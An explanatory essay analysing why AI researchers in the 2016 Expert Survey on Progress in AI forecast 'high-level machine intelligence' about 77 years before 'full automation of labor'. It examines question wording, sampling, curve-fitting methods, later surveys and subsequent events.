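# The gap between "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

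## The two questions and who was asked which

In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of respondents answered a question about every occupation instead, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 122 years.

The researchers who ran the survey called the every-task milestone "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and the every-occupation milestone "full automation of labor" (FAOL). The gap is the 77 years between the forecast for HLMI and the later forecast for FAOL. This is odd because the researchers considered the two questions logically similar, and the small logical difference between them suggests that FAOL should come first. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.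 *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017), a blog post by the survey's lead author, treats it as a matter of logic that FAOL comes before HLMI.

The survey was the first in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) came out as a preprint in 2017 and then as a "Viewpoint" article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The final version's abstract rounds the 122 years to 120.

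The invitation email didn't mention the survey's content or goals, because people with strong views on AI might otherwise have been the most likely to reply. The survey took about twelve minutes, and every tenth person who finished it got $250. Most respondents worked in universities. Respondents were somewhat more junior (8.6 years in the field against 11.1) and less cited than a random sample of people who had not replied, but Grace and colleagues describe these differences as small. Any such skew matters much less for the gap than for the forecasts themselves, since the groups asked each question came from the same pool of respondents.

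### What respondents read

The journal article gives only the core of each definition. The longer text is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, an export of the questionnaire from the survey software. Here are the two questions side by side.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable"; that is, for any of them, "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people |
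| Supporting definition | None | An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| What to ignore | Aspects of tasks where "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as acceptance as a juror | The same, for aspects of occupations |
| Feasibility or adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same words, and a reminder further on |
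| Assumption about science | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions that come first | None | When five particular occupations will be fully automatable |

The rows on what to ignore and on feasibility are nearly identical for the two groups. The article omits both instructions, along with the supporting definition and the assumption about science. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage. If a machine could weigh evidence better than any juror but would not be accepted on a jury, respondents were not to count that against it. Both groups were also told to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them. On this definition, a job is fully automatable once machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, even if every firm still hires people for it. Readers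 who know only the article's short definition of full automation of labor could easily take the forecasts to be about when human work ends. The FAOL group got the feasibility instruction a second time when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable.

HLMI is about tasks, while FAOL is about occupations. Their names also emphasize different things, "intelligence" in one and "labor" in the other, and the article describes the FAOL question as the one that emphasized consequences for employment.

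The two questions also use different verbs. For HLMI, machines "can accomplish" every task, while for FAOL they "could be built" to do any occupation, which on its face would allow for machines that nobody has built yet. The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks in the article, because the FAOL group saw both verbs. They had already read that an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines "can accomplish" it, and FAOL is the state in which all occupations meet that test. They also saw "task" used for a whole occupation, in the phrase "carry out the task". The HLMI group gave dates or chances for HLMI "existing", while the FAOL group gave them for something that would "happen".

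Only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues without major disruption. The questionnaire does not define "major disruption", but presumably a large war or an economic collapse would count. Respondents in the FAOL group could account for such events or ignore them.

The largest difference in what people actually did is the lead-in. An HLMI respondent read a definition and filled in three numbers. A FAOL respondent worked through the following, always in this order:

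1. Three numbers each for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
2. The name of an existing occupation that the respondent expected to be "among the final ones to be fully automatable".
3. Three numbers for that occupation.
4. The definition of full automation of labor, and three numbers for it.

Before these respondents reached the question that produced the 122-year figure, they had entered fifteen numbers about particular jobs. The last three were about a job they had picked for being hard to automate.

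The wording in the exported file may differ from what the first respondents saw. The file's title contains the date 16-05-17, which probably means 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first responses. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the group's page of results, mentions an initial round in which a few people may have seen a slightly different version of a later question, but it reports no such change to the HLMI or FAOL questions.

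### The two splits

The authors divided respondents twice: between HLMI and FAOL, and between two ways of asking for a forecast.

The article is vague about how participants were divided between HLMI and FAOL. Most got the HLMI question, and "a subset" got the FAOL question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, includes a table that lists 259 responses for HLMI and 97 for FAOL in 2016. So a little over a quarter of the people counted there were in the FAOL group.

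These counts include responses that were later removed as invalid. They add up to 356, four more than the 352 respondents reported in the article, and the article's comparison of respondents with non-respondents uses a third total, 406. No published account explains the differences. The number of usable answers was probably lower. The article's chart of HLMI forecasts by citation count covers only 224 people, although some of the others may have been left out because they lacked citation data rather than a valid forecast. There is no comparable figure for the FAOL group.

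Respondents were presumably assigned at random to either the HLMI or the FAOL questions, since the article states that each respondent received a randomized subset of the questions. Both sets carry the heading "1 of 7" in the printout, which suggests that they were alternative openings to the survey and that nobody was meant to see both. But the printout omits part of the randomization logic, as AI Impacts acknowledges, including the rule for this assignment. It does include some other rules. One variable determines which form of the HLMI question appears. Another, apparently a random number up to 100, gave about one respondent in ten an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the question, which would be roughly ten people in the FAOL group.

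The missing rule for assigning the questions matters because the gap compares answers from different people. No respondent gave both the 45-year forecast for all tasks and the 122-year forecast for all jobs. If chance alone determined the groups, their makeup should be similar, and the gap should come mostly from the questions. If something else played a part, differences in makeup could also contribute. There is no sign that anything else did, but with 97 people in one group, even random assignment can produce uneven groups.

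In both groups, half of the respondents got a fixed-probabilities question, in which they estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a fixed-years question, in which they estimated the chance of the milestone within given numbers of years. If the halves were equal, about 130 people answered each form for HLMI and fewer than 50 answered each form for FAOL.

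Both forms measure how likely a respondent thinks it is that a milestone will have arrived by a given year. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents are given three probabilities and supply the years, while in the fixed-years form they are given three years and supply the probabilities. A person with consistent beliefs who expects a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years should, if asked about 40 years, answer 50%. In practice, the fixed-years form produced later forecasts. Earlier surveys about HLMI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting have tended to use fixed years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in that research on which is more accurate.

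The fixed-years form also contains a mistake. The periods were 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL, but 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. AI Impacts attributes the 40 to a typo, and the later surveys kept the 40 so that their results would stay comparable. The article gives the periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, which matches neither version in the printout. These discrepancies are not serious, but they mean that the long-range answers to the two fixed-years questions cannot be compared directly.

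### Where the HLMI definition came from

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already surveyed experts about HLMI, which it defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2016 Expert Survey kept the term but made the definition stricter. Machines now had to do every task, rather than most professions, and do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

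Grace says the authors changed the definition partly because they feared that people had read the old one as a fairly low level of performance. They wanted something closer to what people usually mean by "human-level" or "general" AI, as opposed to systems that do one narrow thing. Grace and colleagues also warned that, other things being equal, the older surveys should show earlier dates because their definition was less strict.

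They were not entirely consistent about this. To show that their results held outside machine learning, they cited a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh and called its HLMI question almost identical to theirs. But according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, Walsh used the older standard of "most human professions". That is a noticeably easier milestone by the argument in their own appendix.

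In their earlier HLMI question, Müller and Bostrom had asked about professions, which are much closer to occupations than to tasks. In its unit, at least, the FAOL question follows theirs more directly than the 2016 HLMI question does, with "most" changed to "all".

The authors thought of the occupations questions as another way of asking about human-level AI. The article's appendix lists three sets of questions for eliciting HLMI forecasts: one about HLMI directly, one about the automation of all human occupations, and one about recent progress in the respondent's own field. The labels in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which repeats both 2016 questions, reflect the same view. The block with the direct question is called "HLMI basic" and the blocks with the occupations are called "HLMI via jobs".

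The questions about recent progress follow an approach of the economist Robin Hanson and do not mention HLMI. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had advanced in that time, as a fraction of the distance between where it stood when they started and roughly human-level ability. If the area covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years and keeps going at the same pace, the time remaining is *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*. For example, an answer of one fifth in ten years implies another forty years. Hanson had found that this method gives much later dates than asking people for a date directly.

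According to AI Impacts, the authors asked in three ways to reduce noise from unknown framing biases. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks about. If each wording pushes people in some unknown direction, several wordings together should be less misleading than any one of them. Following this reasoning, the authors averaged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers for their HLMI forecast. They did not average HLMI with FAOL, and the article reports the two results separately, a few lines apart, as 45 years and 122 years.

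## What the 2016 answers show

The figures of 45 and 122 years are not the answers of a typical respondent. Grace and colleagues calculated them in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability, such as a 50% chance in 40 years.
2. The authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, to estimate what that person would have said about every other year.
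3. They averaged the curves. For each future year, they took the mean of everyone's probability for that year.
4. They found the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

The figures for full automation of labor presumably also average the answers to the two forms of the question, although the article mentions this averaging only for high-level machine intelligence and narrow tasks.

The individual curves come from the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and eventually climbs to 100%. Two numbers determine it: a scale *θ*, which stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and a shape *k*, which controls how sudden the rise is. If *F*(*t*) is the height of the curve at year *t*, and a respondent gave the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the years *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the fitting procedure looks for the *k* and *θ*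 that make

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

as small as possible. This is the method of least squares.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a gamma curve has only two numbers to adjust, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Most of the fits he examined in the 2023 survey were acceptable, but some were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Because every gamma curve rises toward 100%, the method can't represent someone who thinks that machines may never be able to do every job.

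The averaging step is easy to misread. Suppose that three people give the following forecasts:

| | Year of own 50% chance | Chance by year 90 | Chance by year 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 30 | 80% | 85% |
| Person B | 90 | 50% | 60% |
| Person C | 300 | 2% | 5% |
| Average probability | | 44% | 50% |

The median respondent, B, expects a 50% chance by year 90. But the average probability for year 90 is only 44%, so the aggregate forecast doesn't reach 50% until year 110. The average of the three respondents' 50% dates is later still, at year 140. If C's date changed from year 300 to year 3,000, that average would jump to year 1,040, but the aggregate forecast would barely move, because C's 5% probability for year 110 could fall by at most 5 percentage points.

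Averaging probabilities also tends to spread the forecast out. If one respondent in ten were certain of FAOL within 20 years and everyone else gave it no chance, the average for year 20 would be 10%. This probably explains why the aggregate forecasts reach 10% so early, after 9 years for HLMI and 20 for FAOL. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance, the median answers were 15 for HLMI and 50 for FAOL.

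As Grace notes, the article's "median" dates for milestones are generally the dates at which averaged curves reach 50%, not the middle answers, which makes the term confusing.

### The answers before any curve fitting

AI Impacts published the actual medians for both forms of the question. The first three columns come from the fixed-probabilities form and the last three from the fixed-years form.

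| | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Occupation picked as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
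| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

The gap also appears in the median answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. The median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. The article's table of medians lists 100 years for FAOL instead of 90, with the same figures for 10% and 90%. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The gap between the medians is therefore either 50 or 60 years, compared with 77 in the aggregate forecasts. The aggregate gap is larger because of the averaging and because it includes the fixed-years answers, which gave later dates.

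In the fixed-years form, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. Grace drew attention to this difference, which is probably the most striking result in the survey, but the ratio is very sensitive to the small FAOL figure. If the median FAOL answer had been 0.1%, the difference would have been a hundredfold, and if it had been 0%, there would have been no ratio to report. The last column is a better guide to the gap. Because of the typo in the HLMI question, it compares HLMI within 40 years to FAOL within 50. The extra ten years should have raised the FAOL probability, but the median was still only a tenth of that for HLMI, 3% against 30%.

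The gap in years is much smaller at lower probabilities. In the aggregate forecasts, it is only 11 years at the 10% level (9 years for HLMI against 20 for FAOL). But the medians suggest that the two groups disagreed about the chance of an early arrival as well as about the long run. For a 10% chance, the median FAOL answer was more than three times as far off as the median HLMI answer (50 years against 15), while for a 90% chance it was only twice as far off (200 against 100). The small gap at 10% in the aggregate forecasts seems to be largely due to averaging, which gives weight to a minority with early dates.

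The FAOL answers are very close to those for the occupation that respondents had just picked as among the last to become automatable. This makes sense, since all occupations are automatable once the last one is. If anything, the FAOL answers are slightly too early. The median for a 50% chance is 90 years for all occupations but 100 years for the picked occupation, and a consistent respondent cannot expect every occupation to be automatable before one particular occupation is. The article's figure of 100 years for FAOL would remove this inconsistency.

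### AI researchers and the HLMI date

The answers about AI researchers show a more serious inconsistency. The median respondent gave 50 years for a 50% chance that the job would be fully automatable. That is ten years longer than the median for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task, which should include everything an AI researcher does. In the fixed-years form, the median chance within 20 years was 1% for full automation of the AI researcher's job and 10% for HLMI.

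The other three jobs cause no such trouble. Their medians were all earlier than HLMI, as they should be.

Respondents answered the question about AI researchers before they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, and before they read the definition of full automation of labor. So at least part of the difference between the two groups existed before anyone had to think about "all occupations". Respondents also did this job themselves, so unfamiliarity with the work is not a very promising explanation for the late date, although people may have an inflated view of how hard their own job is.

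### How much the form of the question mattered

Forecasts tended to be later in the fixed-years form, most clearly where the two forms overlap. For HLMI, the median respondent gave 40 years for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities form, but only a 30% chance within 40 years in the fixed-years form. For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group gave 50 years for a 10% chance, while the fixed-years group gave a 3% chance within 50 years.

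The size of the effect varied a lot between questions. For truck drivers, the chance within 10 years was 50% in both forms, but the chance within 20 years was 90% in one and 75% in the other. For AI researchers, the chance within 50 years was 50% in one form and 10% in the other.

Grace and colleagues estimated the effect of the question's form on HLMI forecasts with a regression on the logarithm of each respondent's 50% date, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and region. People who got the fixed-probabilities form gave dates about 29% earlier than similar people who got the other form (coefficient −0.34, *p* = 0.044). That is a substantial effect, but the aggregate date for FAOL is 2.7 times as late as the one for HLMI. The gap also appears in each form separately, so a difference between the forms can make the gap look larger or smaller but can't be its cause.

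### Could the groups have been different?

Different people answered the two questions, so the FAOL group might simply have contained more people who expected slow progress. Region is the most obvious characteristic to compare between the groups, because it predicted HLMI dates far better than any other that Grace and colleagues examined. They defined region by where respondents had been undergraduates, not where they worked in 2016. Citation count, seniority and gender made no clear difference, though only about 5% of respondents were women.

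These are the aggregate forecasts by region, in years until a 50% chance:

| Undergraduate region | HLMI | Truck driver | Retail salesperson | Surgeon | AI researcher | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 10 | 10 | 31 | 109 | 104 |
| Europe | Shown only in a chart | 13 | 19 | 46 | 80 | 131 |
| North America | 74 | 11 | 20 | 41 | 124 | 169 |

The gap is 74 years among respondents from Asia and about 95 years among those from North America, so it appears within both regions and is about as large there as in the whole sample.

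The figures also rule out region as the main cause more directly. The most lopsided assignment possible would have put only people who studied in Asia in the HLMI group and only people who studied in North America in the FAOL group. If the same kind of person gave the same answer to both questions, the forecasts would then have been 30 and 74 years, a gap of 44. The actual gap was 77 years, and there is no sign that the groups were so unbalanced. Even Asia, the most optimistic of the three regions on FAOL, gave a later date for it (104 years) than North America, the most pessimistic on HLMI, gave for HLMI (74 years).

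The groups could still have differed in some unmeasured trait, but it would have to predict these forecasts much better than region does. Such a difference seems unlikely if the assignment was random.

The problem with AI researchers appears again in the table, and it is worse. The date for automating the job of AI researcher is 79 years later than the date for HLMI among respondents from Asia, and about 50 years later among those from North America. But the regional figures are rough. In Asia, the date for AI researcher is five years later than the date for all occupations, which include AI researcher. The same people answered both questions, so differences between groups can't be the reason. Some respondents may have been inconsistent, or the fitted curves may have distorted their answers.

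### How precise is the 122-year figure?

The regional HLMI forecasts are based on answers from 68 people from Asia, 58 from Europe and 64 from North America. The article doesn't give these counts for FAOL. If the 97 people in the FAOL group had the same mix of backgrounds as all respondents, each region would have contributed between 25 and 30 people, with about half answering each form of the question. A few unusual answers could therefore change a region's FAOL date by a lot.

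The overall FAOL forecast has a milder version of the same problem. The article gives a 95% confidence band for HLMI, calculated by drawing new samples from the respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the curve each time. It gives no band for FAOL, which would presumably be wider because the FAOL group was less than half the size of the HLMI group.

The fixed-years answers add a further difficulty because none of them goes beyond year 50. This hardly matters for HLMI, where the last answer is for year 40 and the aggregate forecast reaches 50% in year 45. For FAOL, the aggregate forecast does not reach 50% until 72 years after the last year these respondents considered. Beyond year 50, their contribution to the curve comes entirely from the gamma distribution.

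This can make the result very sensitive to small changes in the answers. For a respondent who gave the median answers of 0%, 0.01% and 3% for 10, 20 and 50 years, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after roughly 105 years. If the middle answer is 0.5% instead of 0.01%, the best-fitting curve reaches 50% after roughly 275 years. The respondent now gives a slightly higher probability for the next 20 years, but the curve rises more gradually, so it takes much longer to reach 50%. Respondents who gave either answer probably didn't mean to express a view about the 23rd century.

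Answers of 0% for all three periods would be even harder to deal with, because any curve that starts late enough fits them almost perfectly. The article's description of the method does not cover this case.

But there is evidence of a large gap even without these extrapolations. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities form gave their own dates, and the medians were still decades apart. In the fixed-years form, the two groups gave very different probabilities for the years they were asked about. So the evidence that people gave much later forecasts for FAOL is strong, but the figure of 77 years is only a rough estimate of the difference.

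## Later surveys, reanalysis and events since 2016

With only 97 people in the FAOL group, the 2016 gap could have owed a lot to chance. But AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated both questions in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, and the gap came back both times. Grace and colleagues published the two later surveys together in 2025, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. These are the aggregate forecasts:

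| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap at 10% | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |
| HLMI answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts include invalid answers, while the later ones do not. The text of the journal article gives the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136, but its table gives 2138, which is 122 years after 2016.

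The 2023 survey is the best evidence that the gap is not an accident of a small sample. It had about eight times as many FAOL answers as the first survey, and the researchers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Forecasts differed little between the original two conferences and the new venues, by about six years for FAOL and a few months for HLMI. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, also confirms that the 2023 survey assigned questions to respondents at random. Random assignment is less well documented for 2016.

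The gap in years was smallest in 2023, but relative to the forecasts it was larger than in 2016. In the 2016 survey, the forecast for FAOL was 2.7 times as far off as the one for HLMI. In both later surveys, it was almost four times as far off (93 years compared with 24 in 2023).

The 104-year gap in 2022 may be somewhat unreliable. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between the first two surveys and then 48 years earlier in the third, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13. Grace and colleagues tested the second change on the fixed-probabilities answers, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the extreme answers. They found that the FAOL date moved 38 years earlier, with a 95% interval from 13 to 62 years. This change is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. They report no test of the first change, which could be mostly noise.

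### What the later answers add

Adamczewski lists the median answers for 2023, before any curve fitting:

| | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (within 40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

In the 2023 survey, the medians for a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL are 50 years apart. They were also 50 years apart in 2016, if AI Impacts' figure of 90 years for FAOL is correct. The medians for a 10% chance are 35 years apart in both surveys, so the ten-year gap in the 2023 aggregate forecast again makes the two groups look closer than they were.

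The researchers recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years. That mean implies only about three such answers among the several hundred people who got this form of the question. People who reject the idea of full automation are therefore too few to explain the gap.

The inconsistency over particular jobs got worse. In 2016, AI researcher was the only one of the four named jobs with a later date than HLMI. In 2023, both AI researcher and surgeon did. Respondents also gave a later date for one narrow task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, which they put at 27 years, compared with 24 years for machines doing every task.

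The FAOL date seems to move with the dates for the jobs that are hardest to automate. Truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson all had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, yet FAOL had an earlier one. The date for AI researcher also moved earlier, by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023 on the trimmed measure. Over the same year, the date for the occupation that respondents picked as among the last to be automated moved about 32 years earlier.

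None of this identifies the cause of the gap. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, so the HLMI and FAOL questions still had different lead-ins and assumptions. Repeating the survey can show that these differences matter, but not which of them does. To find that out, the researchers would have had to change one at a time, for example by giving both groups the same lead-in.

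### Extrapolating from progress so far

Respondents also answered the questions about progress in their own area of AI. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years until the area reached human-level performance, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. Hanson had found that this method gave much later dates than asking directly, so the result somewhat reverses his finding.

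It is only weak support for the HLMI date, though. Both HLMI and FAOL require machines to do even the hardest work, while the median projection marks the point when half of the respondents' areas have reached human-level performance. A typical area should reach that level well before the last one. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level performance on every task.

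The 19 years may also be too high. The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the area. The arithmetic may also be wrong, because the formula in the article divides the time a respondent has worked in an area by the fraction of the distance covered, which gives the total time since the respondent started rather than the time left. Someone who saw a quarter of the distance covered in five years would get 20 years, but five of those have already passed. If the researchers applied the formula as written, the time remaining is several years shorter.

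Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them on its blog.

### Two camps

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers rules out the explanation that the gap comes from how curves were fitted to the answers. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. Many individual fits improved, but the aggregate forecasts barely changed. Other standard distributions and a different measure of fit also made little difference.

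He also found that the individual FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The HLMI probabilities don't split like this in any year.

The FAOL date is therefore roughly the year by which as many respondents expect full automation as do not. Few researchers think full automation by that year is about equally likely to happen or not, even though the average probability is 50%. The average would also be 50% if half of the respondents were certain that every job would be automatable by then and the other half were certain of the opposite.

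The FAOL date is also sensitive to small changes in the responses. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 (six years earlier than the published date), rising by about half a percentage point a year. If five respondents in a hundred switched from one camp to the other, the average would shift by five points and the date by about ten years. The same curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents give low probabilities for centuries to come.

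Some of the polarization may come from the method, since the fixed-years answers stop at 2073 and the fitted curves supply the rest.

### Should the two forecasts be one?

Adamczewski recommends a single headline forecast. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, resampling the FAOL answers so that both questions counted equally, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quote the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date.

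He regards the two questions as two wordings of one question, because they are so similar that respondents should in principle give the same answer to both. He also argues that people will remember only one number, and that if researchers publish two, readers can pick the one that suits them. He points out that the researchers who ran the survey already average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although those differ a lot too. He thinks anyone who objects to averaging across wordings should also object to that.

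The last point is weaker than it looks. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms clearly ask about the same event, but it is much less certain that respondents had the same event in mind for HLMI and FAOL. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable and list several ways in which people may have read the two questions differently. If they did, 2073 averages the dates of two different events and is a forecast of neither.

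Equal weights are also hard to justify, because nobody has shown that each wording is equally likely to mislead. If one question produced a distorted answer, half of the distortion would carry over into the headline figure.

The 2073 figure reflects both pooling and Adamczewski's switch from means to medians. He has "moderate" confidence in pooling but "very low" confidence that using medians is an improvement. A pooled date may be a reasonable summary for someone who has room for only one, but it hides the most informative finding, that a change of wording can move these forecasts by decades.

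He is right, however, that people tend to cite only one of the two forecasts. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported either forecast, six gave only HLMI and one gave both HLMI and FAOL.

Seven papers is a small sample, and some of their authors may have had good reasons for the choice. Several were writing about catastrophic risk, for which the capabilities of machines matter more than the automation of jobs. But the later date was easy to find, since both forecasts are in the preprint's abstract, as they are in the abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey. A reader who knew the 2023 survey only through those six papers would think that AI researchers expect machines to match people at everything by about 2047, and wouldn't learn that the answers to a differently worded question put the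 date at 2116.

### The 2016 forecasts against events

As of late 2026, machines have reached neither milestone. This is little evidence for or against the 2016 forecasts, which gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2025. But respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, and machines have since reached some of those.

| Milestone | Respondents | Years until 50% chance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
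| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, including coming up with the theorems | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 30 | 5.6 | Early 2022 |

The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, with very hard problems whose solutions are known. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90. This result came about 24 years earlier than forecast.

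The research milestone is harder to check. It requires a machine to routinely choose theorems as well as prove them, so even a proof of a famous conjecture would not show that the milestone had been met if people had picked the problem.

In 2023 respondents estimated that AI would be able to prove publishable theorems in 22 years. On the fixed-probabilities form of the question, their answers were almost the same as in 2022, although the forecast date for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier.

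The laundry forecast was too early. No robot could fold clothes at the speed of shop staff in early 2022, and respondents in 2023 still gave a date in the future. Robots do fold laundry now, but it is unclear whether any meets the full standard. Many other near-term forecasts also moved later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys, 15 had later dates than in 2016.

Some forecasts were too early and others too late, so there is no simple correction to apply to the long-range dates. HLMI and FAOL both include physical work, and a machine that can win a mathematics contest but can't do a shop assistant's job as well as a person has reached neither. Progress in mathematics therefore doesn't by itself show that 2061 or 2138 is too late, but it does show how large the errors can be. The Putnam forecast was 34 years, not much shorter than the 45 for HLMI, and machines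 needed only about nine.

There is more reason to doubt the FAOL date, because it is much further away and seems to depend on which jobs people think will be automated last. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. If researchers badly underestimated AI progress in this kind of work, the mistake probably affected their FAOL forecasts.

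### An expert forecast from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. The question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and
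- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

This AGI is much easier to reach than HLMI because it doesn't have to do any physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a person. Yet the date is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI three years earlier, perhaps partly because the panel has to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take a while. The question is also about occupations, like the one for FAOL, but the answer is much earlier than 2116. Leaving out physical work could account for much of that difference, and the panels are not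 the same, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the word "occupation" matters.

In its shorter-range forecasts, the panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round in which the median expert expected the best system to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after that round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets.

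## Explanations of the gap

### Why HLMI seems to imply FAOL

Suppose that every occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any given occupation, and so they can do every occupation. HLMI then implies FAOL. An event can't be more probable than something it implies, so for any future year *t*,

P(HLMI by *t*) ≤ P(FAOL by *t*)

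HLMI should therefore reach any given probability no earlier than FAOL. But in all three surveys, HLMI comes before FAOL in the aggregate forecasts, at both 10% and 50% probability.

Grace and colleagues argued more cautiously in 2025 that an occupation might be a complex task, a set of tasks, or something closely related to one of these, so HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that FAOL is close.

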